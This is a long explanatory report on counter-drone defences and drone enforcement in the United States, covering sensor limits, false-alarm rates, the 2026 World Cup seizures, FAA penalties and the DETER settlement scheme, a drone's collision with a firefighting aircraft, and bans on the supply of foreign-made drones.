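Remote ID receivers cannot detect a drone that isn't broadcasting, so airports, stadiums and prisons need other sensors to find one. A counter-drone system combines these sensors, where the law allows, with equipment that jams, takes over or catches the drone. American agencies used such systems at the 2026 football World Cup and seized more than 700 drones, most of which seem to have belonged to hobbyists. The first round of federal counter-drone grants came to about $3.2 million per match. There were no reported drone attacks on matches, so the tournament provides little evidence of how the defences would cope with someone determined to evade them.

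### How sensors find a drone

A radio sensor picks up the link between a drone and its controller, so it can work even if Remote ID is off. Radio sensors around the World Cup stadiums could identify a drone's make and model and locate its take-off point, according to the Miami Herald's *Inside the FBI's battle to keep drones out of World Cup sites*. These sensors generally compare a signal with a library of known ones, so they may not recognise a home-built drone with an unusual radio. They also miss drones that fly a stored route or are controlled through a cable.

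Radar sends out radio pulses and times the echoes, so it works whether or not the drone transmits anything. The strength of an echo is proportional to σ/R⁴, where σ measures how strongly the target reflects and R is its distance, so detection range grows only with the fourth root of σ. If a small drone reflects a hundredth as much as a light aeroplane, the radar can detect it only to about a third of the distance. A more sensitive radar can detect drones farther away, but it also picks up more birds.

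Cameras and microphones usually cover less ground. A camera operator can confirm that a radar echo is a drone and perhaps see whether it is carrying anything, but has to know where to point the camera. Microphones pick up the sound of motors and propellers.

| Sensor | Drones it can miss | Likely false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Radio receiver | Those with no radio link, or an unfamiliar one | Other transmitters on the same frequencies |
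| Radar | Small or very low ones, and any behind buildings | Birds and balloons |
| Camera | Distant ones, and any in fog, darkness or glare | Birds, aircraft lights and stars |
| Microphone | Distant ones, and any near a loud crowd | Engines and garden machinery |

Even a site with all four sensors has little time to act. Officials running the World Cup's drone defences had roughly 90 seconds to decide what to do after detecting a drone, according to *Playbook or Rental?* (2026), an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. A drone flying at 15 metres per second (34 miles per hour) covers 1.35 kilometres in that time. At that speed, a drone launched from the edge of the closed zone, 5.6 kilometres out, would take about six minutes to reach the stadium, but one launched from a nearby car park could be over the stands before officials had made a decision.

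### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose an airport's detection system tracks 10,000 objects in a month, of which 10 are drones and the rest are mostly birds. It flags 95 percent of the drones and only 1 percent of everything else. These invented figures describe a good system, but it would raise about 100 false alarms and 9.5 correct ones, so only 9 percent of its alarms would be real. In symbols:

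share of alarms that are real = sp / (sp + f(1 − p))

Here s is the share of drones the system flags (0.95), f is the share of other objects it flags (0.01), and p is the share of all objects that are drones (0.001). If 1,000 of the 10,000 objects were drones, 91 percent of the objects the same system flagged would be drones.

An airport that stopped flights for half an hour after every alarm would lose about 50 hours a month to false alarms. A second check would reduce these losses. If a camera operator confirms 90 percent of the real drones and wrongly confirms 5 percent of the false alarms, 63 percent of confirmed alarms are real. But the airport would then miss about 15 percent of drones instead of 5 percent, and the check takes time.

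However good their sensors are, guards still have to work out what a drone's operator intends. If one drone in 1,000 carried a weapon, guards with a perfect detector would still go after 999 harmless drones for every dangerous one.

### What uncertain sightings cost at Gatwick and in New Jersey

Human witnesses also raise false alarms, especially at night and after they have heard that drones are in the area. Gatwick, Britain's second-busiest airport, closed its runway on the evening of 19 December 2018 after staff reported drones. New sightings kept it shut for most of the next 33 hours. Airlines cancelled or diverted about 1,000 flights, disrupting travel for about 140,000 passengers. EasyJet alone put its loss at about £15 million.

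Sussex Police collected 129 reports of drones and considered 109 of them credible, but nobody recovered a drone or produced a verified photograph. The police had flown their own drones during the search, and their chief constable accepted that witnesses might have seen some of those. The force arrested a local couple, released them without charge and later paid them £200,000 in a settlement. It closed its investigation in September 2019 without identifying a culprit.

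The closure did millions of pounds of damage, whether the cause was a drone that may have cost a few hundred pounds or only uncertainty about whether one was there. Good sensors could have shortened the closure even without any means of bringing a drone down, because managers would have had a better reason to reopen the runway. Sensors could not have given complete assurance, since every type misses some drones.

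New Jersey residents began reporting mysterious drones at night in November 2024. The FBI received more than 5,000 tips within weeks, and about 100 of them produced leads worth pursuing. In December, federal agencies said people had seen a mixture of lawful drones, aeroplanes, helicopters and stars. The FAA nevertheless banned drone flights over some sites in the state for about a month, which stopped lawful operators from flying there. In January 2025 the White House said the FAA had authorised many of the drones for research and other purposes.

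### Airport closures in Europe

European airports closed repeatedly after drone reports in autumn 2025. The closures were real, but the evidence for the drones is uneven.

| Closure | Public evidence | What remains unconfirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Copenhagen, 22 September 2025 | Police reported seeing large drones | The operator and launch site; police recovered no drone |
| Oslo, the same night | Reported sightings | Whether there was a drone, and any link with Copenhagen |
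| Munich, 2 and 3 October 2025 | Reported sightings, some by police | The type of drone and who flew it |
| Vilnius, several nights in October 2025 | Authorities recovered smugglers' balloons | Little, but these were not drones |

DroneXL (2026) describes the Copenhagen and Oslo closures as coordinated drone operations. It cites a classified German report, which outsiders can't check, as confirmation that military surveillance drones had shut Munich. The Danish prime minister suggested that Russia could have been behind the Copenhagen incident, but that doesn't establish who flew the drones.

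Reports of drones continued in 2026. Disruptions at German airports jumped early that year, but they can't be counted as confirmed drones, because a report can disrupt an airport even if no drone was there.

### Who may bring down a drone in the United States

Until December 2025, American police could not lawfully jam or seize a drone in flight on their own authority. Federal law treats a drone as an aircraft, so disabling one can be a crime. Communications law prohibits jammers, partly because they can cut off emergency radios and phones. Using some detection equipment was also legally risky. Autonomy Global's *Breaking the Law Within the Law* explains that only a few federal agencies could use tools that decoded or decrypted a drone's radio signals.

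Congress had exempted the defence and energy departments from some of these laws, and in 2018 it gave similar powers to the Justice Department and DHS. GAO's *Aviation Safety* (2024) found that under airport response plans, local police would be the first to deal with a drone, but the police had no power to stop it. DHS or the Justice Department could use counter-drone equipment at an airport if, for example, the drone posed a credible threat and the head of either department had designated the airport for an emergency response.

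Federal teams could not meet the demand from elsewhere either. Since 2018, venues had asked the FBI and DHS for counter-drone help 121,000 times and received it 77 times, or about once per 1,570 requests, according to CSIS. An FBI official told Congress in September 2025 that coverage reached 0.05 percent of more than 240,000 events, or roughly 120, according to C-UAS Hub.

The SAFER SKIES Act, part of the defence act for fiscal 2026, became law on 18 December 2025. It lets state, local, tribal and territorial police and prison agencies act against a drone that poses a "credible threat" to people, a large public gathering, critical infrastructure or a prison. Officers must first complete federal training, and DHS and the Pentagon must approve the equipment, according to the law firm Fox Rothschild (2026). The act covers airports, but only law enforcement may use the power, so a private company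 that runs an airport or stadium still cannot jam a drone itself.

The detailed rules took effect only on 1 July 2026, nearly three weeks into the World Cup. Until then, 60 state and local officers who had taken a two-week FBI course in Alabama worked as temporary federal officers under federal supervision. According to ASIS International's *U.S. Federal Agencies Issue Rule* (2026), the public could comment on the rules until 4 September. CTIA, which represents the wireless industry, has asked the Federal Communications Commission to reconsider four related decisions. CTIA argues that one of them departs from the commission's own interpretation of jamming, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *CTIA Seeks Reconsideration of Four C-UAS Actions* (2026).

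The new act's threat test may not cover every drone that officials want to take down. Route Fifty's *How the World Cup became a ‘forcing function’ for drone security* (2026) quotes the FBI's director, Kash Patel, telling drone operators, "If you're in the space, we're going to take you down." A police force that applied this policy under the act would need to explain why each hobbyist who strayed into the space by mistake posed a credible threat.

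### How to stop a drone over a crowd

Shooting down a drone above a full stadium would drop debris on the spectators. Jamming is also risky there, because the airwaves are crowded with other signals and the jammed drone could land on people. According to CSIS, agencies therefore favoured equipment that captures the drone intact.

One method is to take over the drone by radio. The equipment reads the link between the drone and its controller, sends commands in the same format until the drone responds, and lands it in a chosen place. The Miami Herald reports that the FBI did this more than once near SoFi Stadium in Los Angeles. The method works only if the equipment can imitate the drone's radio link, so it suits popular consumer models better than home-built ones and can't stop a drone flying without a link.

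Fortem's system uses an interceptor drone to fire a tethered net at the target and tow it away. This doesn't require a radio link, but the interceptor has to catch the target in time. Police in Kansas City also had radio guns that disrupt a drone's signals and force it to land, according to Axios' *How law enforcement is stopping drones at the World Cup* (2026).

### The World Cup figures

The United States hosted 78 World Cup matches in 11 cities over 39 days, beginning on 11 June 2026. Andrew Giuliani, who led the White House task force, told ABC News that every match in the country and one fan festival in each city would have counter-drone protection (*All 78 World Cup matches have counter-drone technology*, 2026). The FBI ran the defences in Los Angeles, Miami and New York, and DHS ran them in the other eight cities.

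Officials released running totals during the World Cup. *World Cup Drone Violations Draw Federal Response* (Ryan, 2026) gives the figures for the first six days, and *More than 1,000 drones detected since start of World Cup* (AFP, 2026) covers roughly the first half. *FBI agents seized more than 700 illegal drones during World Cup* (Putman, 2026) gives the final number of detections. "Mitigated" generally means that a counter-drone team stopped or diverted the drone.

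| Period | Detected | Mitigated | Seized |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 to 16 June, DHS venues only | 145 | 55 | 39 |
| To 28 June, all venues | 1,139 | More than 300 | More than 500 |
| Whole tournament | More than 1,600 | No total in the final announcements | More than 700 |

The 700 seizures equal 44 percent of the 1,600 detections, but the share of illegal drones seized could be higher or lower. Some detected drones had permission to fly. In The Drone Girl's *700+ drones seized at World Cup* (2026), Ana Healander of Airspace Link, which supplied software in Kansas City, says these included media, police and rescue drones there. The sensors presumably also missed some illegal drones, and officials haven't said whether they counted a drone that appeared on two days once or twice. If 300 of the detections were authorised flights, the rate would rise to 54 percent. If all 1,600 were illegal and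 the sensors missed another 400, it would fall to 35 percent.

A seizure also doesn't show that anyone stopped the drone in time. ABC7 Los Angeles' *More than 300 drones have been seized since start of World Cup* (2026) reports that agents took drones both from the air and from operators' hands. An agent who confiscates a drone after it lands has caught an offender, but the drone may already have flown over the crowd. A drone that a team turned back without catching its operator would count as a failure in the 44 percent.

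The running totals of seizures and mitigations match only loosely. In the first six days, DHS teams mitigated at least 16 drones that they did not seize. By 28 June, seizures exceeded mitigations by about 200, so agents had probably taken many drones without stopping them in flight. In a later statement, published in the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Celebrates Successful Counter-Drone Efforts* (2026), Patel said that agencies "took down over 700 drones", but that is the number of seizures.

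Based on figures through 28 June, teams mitigated about 26 percent of detected drones. At earlier major events, the FBI had used technical means against about 175 of more than 1,400 illegal drones, or about 12.5 percent, according to Autonomy Global's *FIFA’s World Cup Will Be America’s Biggest Counter‑UAS Stress Test*. Wider legal powers and more equipment could explain the increase, although officials may have defined the categories differently.

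Kansas City published a more useful local record. In about the first week, a joint team detected 19 drones, contacted operators 18 times, seized 14 drones and issued five federal criminal citations, according to HSToday's *Eight Drones Seized and Two Violation Notices Issued* (2026). With officers already nearby, police could evidently find most of the operators of the drones they detected. The figures exclude any drones the team failed to detect.

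Publicity about the seizures doesn't seem to have kept many hobbyists away. There were about 21 detections per American match up to 28 June (53 matches) and about 18 afterwards (25 matches). This comparison is rough because the counts include detections at fan festivals, but the daily total fell mostly because there were fewer matches.

### Who was flying, and did anyone attack?

Most of the operators appear to have been careless. DroneDJ's *1,100 drones challenge FIFA World Cup security, 500 already seized* (2026) reports that New York police had seized or mitigated 97 drones by early July, and that nearly all of those confiscated were ordinary hobbyist models. Law enforcement sources also gave the Miami Herald the impression that the pilots were careless, and many of the pilots were surprised when agents approached them. *Drone seizures and arrests for flying too close to World Cup events*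 (Skores, 2026) describes a Texas man who faced charges after trying to film a church in Houston.

Healander said high-risk flights in Kansas City were "a small slice of the total". Her company sells software for sorting harmless flights from dangerous ones, so she had a commercial reason to say this, but it is consistent with what police said elsewhere. No agency has published a breakdown of all 700 seizures by what the operators intended.

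The number of people charged is also unclear. Prosecutors had charged at least six by late June, four in Houston, according to ABC13 Houston's *4 people facing charges after violating flight restrictions near FIFA Fan Festival* (2026), and one each in Atlanta and North Texas, according to Ryan. The FBI had cited scores of other pilots within the first week. By 16 July it would confirm only "several arrests", according to Shepardson's *US agencies have seized more than 700 drones near World Cup sites* (2026). These figures suggest that agents mostly seized the drone and cited the pilot.

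There was no known drone attack on the tournament. The White House's *Federal Success Stories & Metrics* (2026) records that the tournament ended "without any major incidents". An Iran-linked group claimed to have broken into the FBI's counter-drone video feeds, but a cybersecurity company found that the group's evidence was old marketing footage.

In the most serious case, which concerned a different event, prosecutors charged five men in June with plotting to fly explosive drones over a martial arts show at the White House. *2 more suspects charged in multi-state White House UFC attack plot* (Soisson, 2026) reports further charges. Investigators learned of the plot four days before the show because one suspect's mother contacted the authorities. Law enforcement sources told ABC News that World Cup matches could be another target, but by early July officials had not linked the plot to the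 tournament.

There may have been no attack because the defences deterred people, or because nobody planned one. CSIS points out that the command arrangements had been tested only against hobbyists. A drone flying a stored route would have been harder to detect by radio and impossible to stop by taking over the control link.

### What the protection cost

In 2025, Congress provided $500 million for counter-drone grants. DHS awarded the first half to the 11 host states and the Washington region. Other spending is harder to attribute to counter-drone work.

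| Spending | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| First counter-drone grants | $250 million | Host states and the Washington region |
| Second counter-drone grants | $250 million | Other states and longer-term protection |
| Pentagon support | Access to more than $100 million of equipment | World Cup counter-drone work |
| Host-city security grants | $625 million | General security, planning and other costs |

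The Pentagon figure comes from Air University, an American military college. It is the value of equipment that agencies could use, so adding it to the grants would mix equipment value with spending.

The first $250 million works out to about $3.2 million for each of the 78 matches. Including the fan festivals, and assuming each city's festival ran for all 39 days, it is roughly $490,000 per protected event day. Both figures understate the cost by leaving out federal salaries, the FBI's training centre and police overtime. But they also overstate it, because cities will keep the equipment and did not have all of it working in time. A 76-day DHS shutdown delayed the grants, and The Drone Girl reports that Philadelphia and New York struggled to get their equipment running.

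Missouri received $14.2 million of equipment, which would cost $2.4 million per match if it were used only for Kansas City's six matches. If it lasted five years and protected 50 events a year, it would cost about $57,000 per event, before staff and repairs. The grant ends in September 2028, so the lower figure depends on local budgets paying for upkeep after that.

Protecting one match costs $3.2 million, enough to buy more than 10,000 drones at $300 each. The ratio shows how cheaply an attacker can force a defender to spend money, but whether the spending is worthwhile depends on the harm it prevents. If a successful attack would do $1 billion of damage (an invented figure), protection would pay for itself by preventing one attack in about 310 matches. The World Cup provides no evidence of how often protection would prevent an attack.

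Lawful operators also faced limits. The FAA imposed about 250 temporary flight restrictions, and each stadium's match-day zone covered about 37 square miles (97 square kilometres). A roof inspector or wedding photographer who wanted to fly a drone inside it had to get permission or wait. Nobody appears to have counted the flights these restrictions prevented.

Counter-drone equipment can disrupt legitimate activity. DHS warned in May that uncoordinated systems could interfere with one another, and that one agency's jammer could disrupt another's emergency radio. As of March 2026, when GAO last updated its recommendation, the FAA had not shown how it would assess the equipment's effects on routine drone traffic.

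### Can the protection spread beyond selected sites?

The 121,000 requests since 2018 amount to roughly 15,000 a year. Equipping that many events would cost about $860 million a year at $57,000 each, or $36 billion at Kansas City's $2.4 million per match. The higher figure is unrealistic because events such as county fairs don't need World Cup-level protection, but even the lower one would exceed the entire grant programme every year.

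Trained staff may be a tighter limit than money. FedScoop reports that the FBI expects to train 250 more officers by the end of the next fiscal year, bringing the total to about 310. If each site needs five officers, about the average per host city at the World Cup, they could cover 62 sites at once, fewer than the number of games on a busy college football Saturday. Rich Fahle, another Airspace Link executive, told Route Fifty that most police departments have no unit whose job is to run this equipment, and that cities are unsure who should own or staff it.

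Detecting drones and sending officers on foot to find the pilots costs less to expand than interception, because it needs less specialised equipment. It was how agents most commonly dealt with pilots at the World Cup. At the Super Bowl, agents also used their own drones to see suspected operators within about 60 seconds, Autonomy Global reports. Looking for the pilot works well against a hobbyist standing in a car park, but protects much less against someone who launches a drone on a stored route and leaves.

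The equipment is more useful at permanent sites than at occasional events. A prison or large airport can run the same sensors every day, and its staff learn to recognize local birds and regular air traffic on the screen. Prisons also face smugglers who return repeatedly to the same few acres, so one installation can intercept many deliveries. With a wildfire, nobody knows in advance where to put the sensors.

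## What happens to operators who break the rules?

Most operators who break a drone rule in the United States probably never hear from the FAA. In 2025 the agency announced fines for 18 operations, but received more than 100 reports a month of drones near airports. Since January 2026 it has had to take legal action over most violations, but it still has to find the operator. Criminal cases are rare, but they can be expensive for the operator. A man whose drone hit a firefighting aircraft over Los Angeles in January 2025 went to prison for two weeks and had to pay $156,500.

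### From breach to penalty

No agency appears to publish figures that follow drone breaches from the flight to the fine. The best number for each stage comes from a different place or period:

| Stage | Best American figure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Breaches | 22.4% of flights in one study went above 400 feet | Five places, and some of the flights were probably legal |
| Sightings reported | More than 100 a month near airports | Many were never confirmed as drones |
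| Operators identified | No national count | Known mostly from single events |
| Cases opened | No public count | The FAA keeps the records internally |
| Penalties proposed | $341,413 against 27 people, October 2022 to June 2024 | Operators can contest a proposed penalty |
| Penalties imposed | 18 operations fined and 8 remote pilots' certificates suspended or revoked, announced for 2025 | May overlap with the row above |
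| Penalties paid | No public total | |

The FAA proposed penalties against about 1.3 people a month in the period shown, or roughly one for every 80 sighting reports. This ratio gives only a rough idea of an operator's odds of being penalized, because some reports did not involve a drone and some penalties began with a police report rather than a sighting report.

### How many flights break a rule?

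The figure for breaches comes from the A50 study in Indiana and Florida, in which ASSURE had height data for 6,037 flights. Of these, 1,354 (22 percent) rose above 400 feet at some point. The share of flying time spent above 400 feet was smaller, at about 14 percent as measured by the drones' position messages.

Some of the high flights were probably legal. A commercial pilot who stays within 400 feet of a building or mast may fly up to 400 feet above its top. The researchers checked 88 flights near structures in Fishers, Indiana, and all stayed within that limit.

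They also compared flights around three airports with the approvals that the FAA's automated system had issued for the same time and place:

| Airport | Flights compared | No matching approval | Above the local height limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Columbus, Indiana | 409 | 333 (81%) | 218 (53%) |
| Daytona Beach, Florida | 335 | 156 (47%) | 161 (48%) |
| Terre Haute, Indiana | 376 | 255 (68%) | 99 (26%) |
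| All three | 1,120 | 744 (66%) | 478 (43%) |

An unmatched flight may still be legal, because the automated system is only one way to get permission. Police forces and other public bodies can fly under certificates that the FAA issues separately, and commercial operators can apply to the agency directly. Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University, for example, holds several permissions for flights around its campus beside the Daytona Beach airport. The researchers had no records of these permissions to check the flights against.

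A match does not prove that a flight was legal either, because the researchers matched flights to approvals by time and place, and an approval could have belonged to someone else flying nearby. This is most likely at Daytona Beach, where the system issued 3,344 approvals in about a year, compared with 282 at Columbus.

The researchers had some reason to suspect that many operators were not asking for approval. Approvals clustered at the outer edges of the airports' zones, while the drones the researchers detected were mostly closer in. Permissions granted separately could explain part of that difference, but the study can't show how much.

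### Few breaches lead to a report or a name

Hardly any of these flights seem to have led to a sighting report. The FAA's database lists 28 reports near the three airports over about ten years, and only five from the first nine months of 2024, when most of the sampling took place. ASSURE's sensors recorded 478 flights above the local height limits in roughly a year. Drones are hard for pilots to see. In earlier flight tests that ASSURE cites, pilots spotted only 13.6 percent of drones hovering in place.

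Finding the operator is harder still, since a Remote ID signal often fades, isn't received or leads to no registered owner. Operators are much easier to find where officers and sensors are already in place. *Chinese national sentenced following drone flight during restricted launch*, from the US Air Force's investigators (AFOSI), describes how security staff at a California launch base tracked a drone into closed airspace and found its operator in a nearby park with the drone hidden in his jacket.

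The cases that end in fines show the same pattern. The FAA (2024) described six of the 27 people against whom it had proposed penalties. Two had flown close to helicopters, one of them a sheriff's aircraft searching for a burglary suspect, and the other four had flown at or near major sporting events. Police were probably close by in most of these cases, so the list is better evidence of where operators get caught than of where they break rules.

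The register seems to have played little part in finding operators who broke the rules. DroneXL (2026) notes that every operator on the FAA's latest list of fines lacked a commercial pilot's certificate and had failed to register the drone. Investigators must have identified them some other way, such as through an officer at the scene or a video posted online.

### From counselling to mandatory legal action

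The FAA used to counsel careless operators who were willing and able to follow the rules, a step it calls a compliance action. It seems to have published no yearly count of these actions, so outsiders can't tell how many people it counselled for each person it fined.

In June 2025 President Trump signed an executive order requiring full enforcement against drone operators who endanger the public, violate airspace restrictions or use a drone to commit another crime. On 21 January 2026 the FAA made legal action mandatory in those cases. Most drone violations no longer qualify for counselling alone, according to the Federal Register (2026), the US government's official journal. The instruction covers everyone at the agency who investigates, reports or processes drone violations (National Agricultural Aviation Association, *FAA Implements Special Emphasis Enforcement Program for UAS Operations*,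 2026).

An ordinary case goes through several hands:

1. An FAA safety office investigates and writes a report.
2. Managers in that office review the report and send it to the agency's lawyers.
3. The lawyers check the evidence and the law.
4. If they decide to proceed, they propose a fine or action against the pilot's certificate. In urgent cases they can revoke the certificate at once.
5. The operator can accept the penalty or contest it.

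Penalizing operators takes a long time. One person flew a drone near the Super Bowl stadium in Arizona in February 2023, and the $14,790 fine came in 2025, at least 22 months later. Making legal action mandatory sends more cases through the same process, which could lengthen the delays unless the FAA adds staff or settles cases faster.

In April 2026 the FAA introduced a scheme called DETER to settle cases faster with individuals who have not broken drone rules before. The FAA sends the operator a notice with a reduced fine or a shorter suspension. An operator who accepts must admit the violation, give up any appeal, and pay the fine or surrender the certificate within ten days of the FAA issuing the notice. The violation stays on the operator's record, and nobody can use the scheme twice.

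DETER does not cover armed drones, drug offences, flights that break restrictions around the president, or especially reckless conduct. The FAA also chooses where and when to offer it, starting with places where it expects many drones. Police can report violations to the agency in real time under the scheme. The FAA (2026) planned to use DETER around the World Cup, where agents later seized hundreds of drones.

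The offer leaves people with a good defence only ten days to find a lawyer, and some may pay a small fine for a legal flight because contesting it would cost more. The FAA does not appear to have published how many people have accepted.

### How much do operators pay?

The published totals are small. The FAA proposed $341,413 in fines between October 2022 and June 2024, an average of about $12,600 per person. *FAA Steps Up Drone Enforcement in 2025* (FAA, 2026) lists 18 fines ranging from $1,771 to $36,770, the largest for flying near emergency aircraft during a wildfire. The agency also suspended or revoked the certificates of eight remote pilots in 2025. One of them had flown a drone that became entangled with a paraglider, forcing the paraglider's pilot to make an emergency landing.

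Congress raised the maximum fine to $75,000 per violation in 2024, but the known fines since then are well below that. A person who flew a drone in restricted airspace near Mar-a-Lago, President Trump's Florida home, in January 2025 received a fine of $20,371, or 27 percent of the maximum for a single violation.

Businesses may face larger sums. The chief executive of the drone maker Hylio says the FAA wants nearly $290,000 from a farm-drone company in the Pacific Northwest, according to Dorenkamp (2026), in *Ag drone boom brings increased oversight and potentially costly fines*. The alleged violations include spreading fertiliser without the required certificate. If this second-hand figure is right, one company faces a penalty equal to 85 percent of the total the FAA proposed for those 27 people. Companies are also much easier to find than hobbyists because they have customers and a business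 address.

None of these figures measures how much money the government received. An operator may negotiate a lower penalty, win the case or fail to pay, and the FAA gave no total for payments in either announcement. DETER should narrow the gap between penalties and payments in the cases it covers, because the operator has to send proof of payment with the signed notice.

The lack of figures is partly an old problem. In its 2019 review, GAO found that the FAA had not fully analysed its drone safety data for trends. Staff could not easily pick out the entries that concerned drones, and the agency had no plan to identify which data would show whether its approach was working. Inspectors at almost all of the 11 offices GAO visited also said they knew too little about drones.

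GAO closed its recommendation on data after checking again in 2020. By then the FAA was using its enforcement records and targeted surveillance by its district offices, and officials met weekly to review the results. This may have left the agency better informed, but it did not give the public a count for each stage. The FAA told Congress in 2021 that it logs every investigation in one database and manages every enforcement case in another, so it could presumably publish most of the missing numbers.

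### The drone that hit a firefighting aircraft

On 9 January 2025 Peter Akemann, a 56-year-old video game developer, parked on the top floor of a car park in Santa Monica and launched a drone towards the Palisades fire. The FAA had closed the airspace around the fires to drones. The aviation news service AIN (2025) identifies the drone as a DJI Mini 3 Pro. Akemann's lawyer later said his client wanted to see whether the fire had destroyed a friend's house.

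Akemann flew the drone at least 2,500 metres and lost sight of it, according to the Justice Department's *Culver City Man Agrees to Plead Guilty to Recklessly Crashing Drone* (2025). The drone then hit a Super Scooper, a water-scooping firefighting plane that the government of Quebec had lent with its crew. After the two crew members landed, mechanics found a hole of about 3 by 6 inches (8 by 15 centimetres) in the left wing.

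The plane was out of service for four days according to *LA County man gets two weeks over drone crash* (Courthouse News, 2025), or about five according to *Drone pilot agrees to plead guilty in collision that grounded aircraft* (Winton and Fry, 2025). It was one of only two Super Scoopers available at the time (*Man Who Crashed Drone into Firefighting Airplane Gets Jailtime*, PetaPixel, 2025).

The FBI recovered the remains of the drone. Investigators do not seem to have explained publicly how they traced it to Akemann. He did not admit that the drone was his until after agents had searched his home. His lawyer said Akemann had not known about the collision and had assumed that the drone ran out of power or hit a tree. The prosecutor told the court that Akemann "didn't report himself or turn himself in".

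Prosecutors filed the charge and a plea agreement on 31 January, 22 days after the collision. Akemann agreed to plead guilty to unsafe operation of an unmanned aircraft, a misdemeanour with a maximum sentence of one year. He also agreed to do 150 hours of community service and to pay for the damage, which had cost at least $65,169 to repair.

His lawyer asked for no prison time, and the prosecutors asked for 30 days. In September Judge Michael Fitzgerald sentenced him to 14 days in prison, followed by 30 days of home detention, as ABC7's *Culver City man who crashed drone into Super Scooper gets 2 weeks* (2025) reports. The judge also imposed a $9,500 fine and $147,000 in restitution, including the rent Los Angeles County had paid for the plane while it was grounded. He said the drone could have brought the plane down and a prison term was necessary to deter others.

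The case is unusual because the drone hit a plane. The FBI told NBC Los Angeles that unauthorised drone incidents over the fires were "well into the double digits" within days. Most of those drones presumably flew home and left no wreckage to examine. Restitution made up 94 percent of what Akemann had to pay, so the same flight would have cost him far less if the drone had missed the plane, and probably nothing if nobody had traced it.

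### What is the threat of a fine worth?

A simple formula shows how quickly the threat shrinks when each stage can fail:

expected penalty = chance of detection × chance of identification × chance of sanction × size of penalty

Suppose the authorities detect 5 percent of illegal flights, identify the operator in half of those cases, and fine a tenth of the people they identify $5,000 each. These values are invented for illustration, since nobody has measured the real ones. The expected penalty per flight is:

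0.05 × 0.5 × 0.1 × $5,000 = $12.50

Only one illegal flight in 400 leads to a fine. A tenfold increase in the fine would raise the expected penalty to $125. Identification cannot rise tenfold from 50 percent, so a fair comparison of the two policies needs a lower starting point, such as 5 percent:

| Policy | Operators identified | Fine | Expected penalty per flight | Chance of at least one fine in 100 flights |
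|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 5% | $5,000 | $1.25 | 2.5% |
| Tenfold fine | 5% | $50,000 | $12.50 | 2.5% |
| Tenfold identification | 50% | $5,000 | $12.50 | 22% |

In theory, the last two policies are equally strong, and the larger fine costs the government much less because it needs no extra receivers or officers. A cautious person who weighs the odds might even fear a rare $50,000 fine more than a likelier $5,000 one.

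In practice, people who break rules seldom make this calculation. Criminologists have generally found that the likelihood of getting caught deters people more than the severity of the punishment, though there seems to be no such study of drone operators. A hobbyist who has flown over a stadium 20 times without trouble has learned to expect no penalty, and a higher maximum penalty does not change that experience. But if one in five flyers at the local park has been fined, the others will hear about it.

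Very large fines are also less of a deterrent than they appear. Many hobbyists could not pay $50,000, and officials may hesitate to demand it for a holiday video. If raising a fine tenfold made officials half as likely to impose it, the expected penalty would rise only fivefold.

DETER instead accepts a smaller penalty in return for a faster and more certain one. In the first example, suppose a quick settlement halved the fine to $2,500 but let the FAA sanction half of the people it identified instead of a tenth. The expected penalty would rise from $12.50 to $31.25. The FAA would still have to identify the operator, and DETER makes that easier only where police are already watching.

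Neither approach does much to deter people who don't know the rules or people who profit heavily from breaking them. Someone who has never heard of a flight restriction expects no penalty, however likely one is. If a smuggler earns $1,000 per delivery, another invented figure, and has a one in 400 chance of being fined, the fine would have to be $400,000 to cancel out the profit. That is more than five times the legal maximum for a single violation. Only the prospect of prison or of losing the delivery is likely to deter the smuggler, and both depend on someone catching the operator or the drone. Sellers and importers are easier to find, which is one reason governments also penalise them.

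## Do bans on sale, import or possession work better?

There is no good evidence yet that bans on supply work better than rules on flying. Since December 2025 the United States has refused to approve most new models of foreign-made drones, but shops can still sell older models and owners can keep what they have. Beijing went much further on 15 November 2026, making it illegal to keep a drone in the city, even one already owned. That ban is less than three weeks old and relies on police powers that most governments don't use over ordinary consumer goods.

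### The case for controlling supply

A supply ban avoids the hardest part of enforcing flight rules, which is finding the operator. If a drone never reaches a shop, police don't have to catch someone flying it outside a stadium, whether that person would have been careless or determined. Importers and sellers are fewer and easier to find than operators, and officials can seize their goods. Proposals to limit the release of AI models rest on much the same reasoning.

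The main weakness is that people already own millions of drones. Suppose the United States has 2.9 million, roughly the total of the FAA's estimates for 2025, and one in five breaks or ends up abandoned each year. That rate is invented for illustration. Each year's fleet is then:

next year's fleet = 0.8 × this year's fleet + new drones

Sales of 580,000 a year would keep the fleet steady. The table shows what happens if a ban reduces them:

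| New drones each year | Fleet after three years | Fleet after five years |
|---|---|---|
| 580,000 | 2.9 million | 2.9 million |
| 290,000 | 2.2 million | 1.9 million |
| None | 1.5 million | 0.95 million |

Even a perfect ban on new drones would leave about half the fleet flying after three years. The decline could be slower, because owners who can't buy a replacement have more reason to repair an old drone. Home-built and smuggled drones count as new drones in this formula.

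### What the American rule stops

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) regulates devices that use radio. Most electronic devices need its approval before anyone can import, advertise or sell them in the United States. The FCC also keeps a Covered List of communications equipment that poses an unacceptable risk to national security, and equipment on the list cannot get new approvals. The FCC (2026) explains that it cannot add to the list on its own initiative and must follow decisions by national security authorities.

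On 22 December 2025 the FCC added all foreign-made drones to the list, along with critical components such as flight controllers, motors and cameras. The listing is based on place of manufacture, so it also covers drones that American companies build abroad. The law firm Pillsbury notes that DJI and Autel, another Chinese manufacturer, face additional restrictions because a defence law names them.

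The FCC applies the ban on components only to parts designed mainly for drones, so an ordinary camera that somebody could attach to a drone is unaffected. Generic batteries probably did not need FCC approval before the listing, and the listing does not change that. Somebody building a drone at home can therefore still easily buy some of the parts.

The ban was meant to protect national security rather than to make flying safer. The agencies behind it cited the risk of attacks, surveillance and data theft, and argued that reliance on foreign drones was weakening American manufacturers. The FCC (2025) also mentioned criminals, terrorists and the upcoming World Cup when it announced the decision. But the ban does not affect where people fly, and an American-made drone can ground a firefighting aircraft as easily as a Chinese one. A fall in drone sightings near airports would therefore be a poor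 test of whether the ban is achieving its main aim.

### What stays on sale

The December listing left existing approvals in place, so shops could still import and sell any model the FCC had already approved, and owners could keep flying the drones they had. Some accounts overstated the ban. Gates's *How a DJI Ban Could Impact the Drone Industry* said that readers would not be able to buy new DJI drones, but the FCC's answers contradict this for approved models. American shops were still selling the small DJI Neo in 2026.

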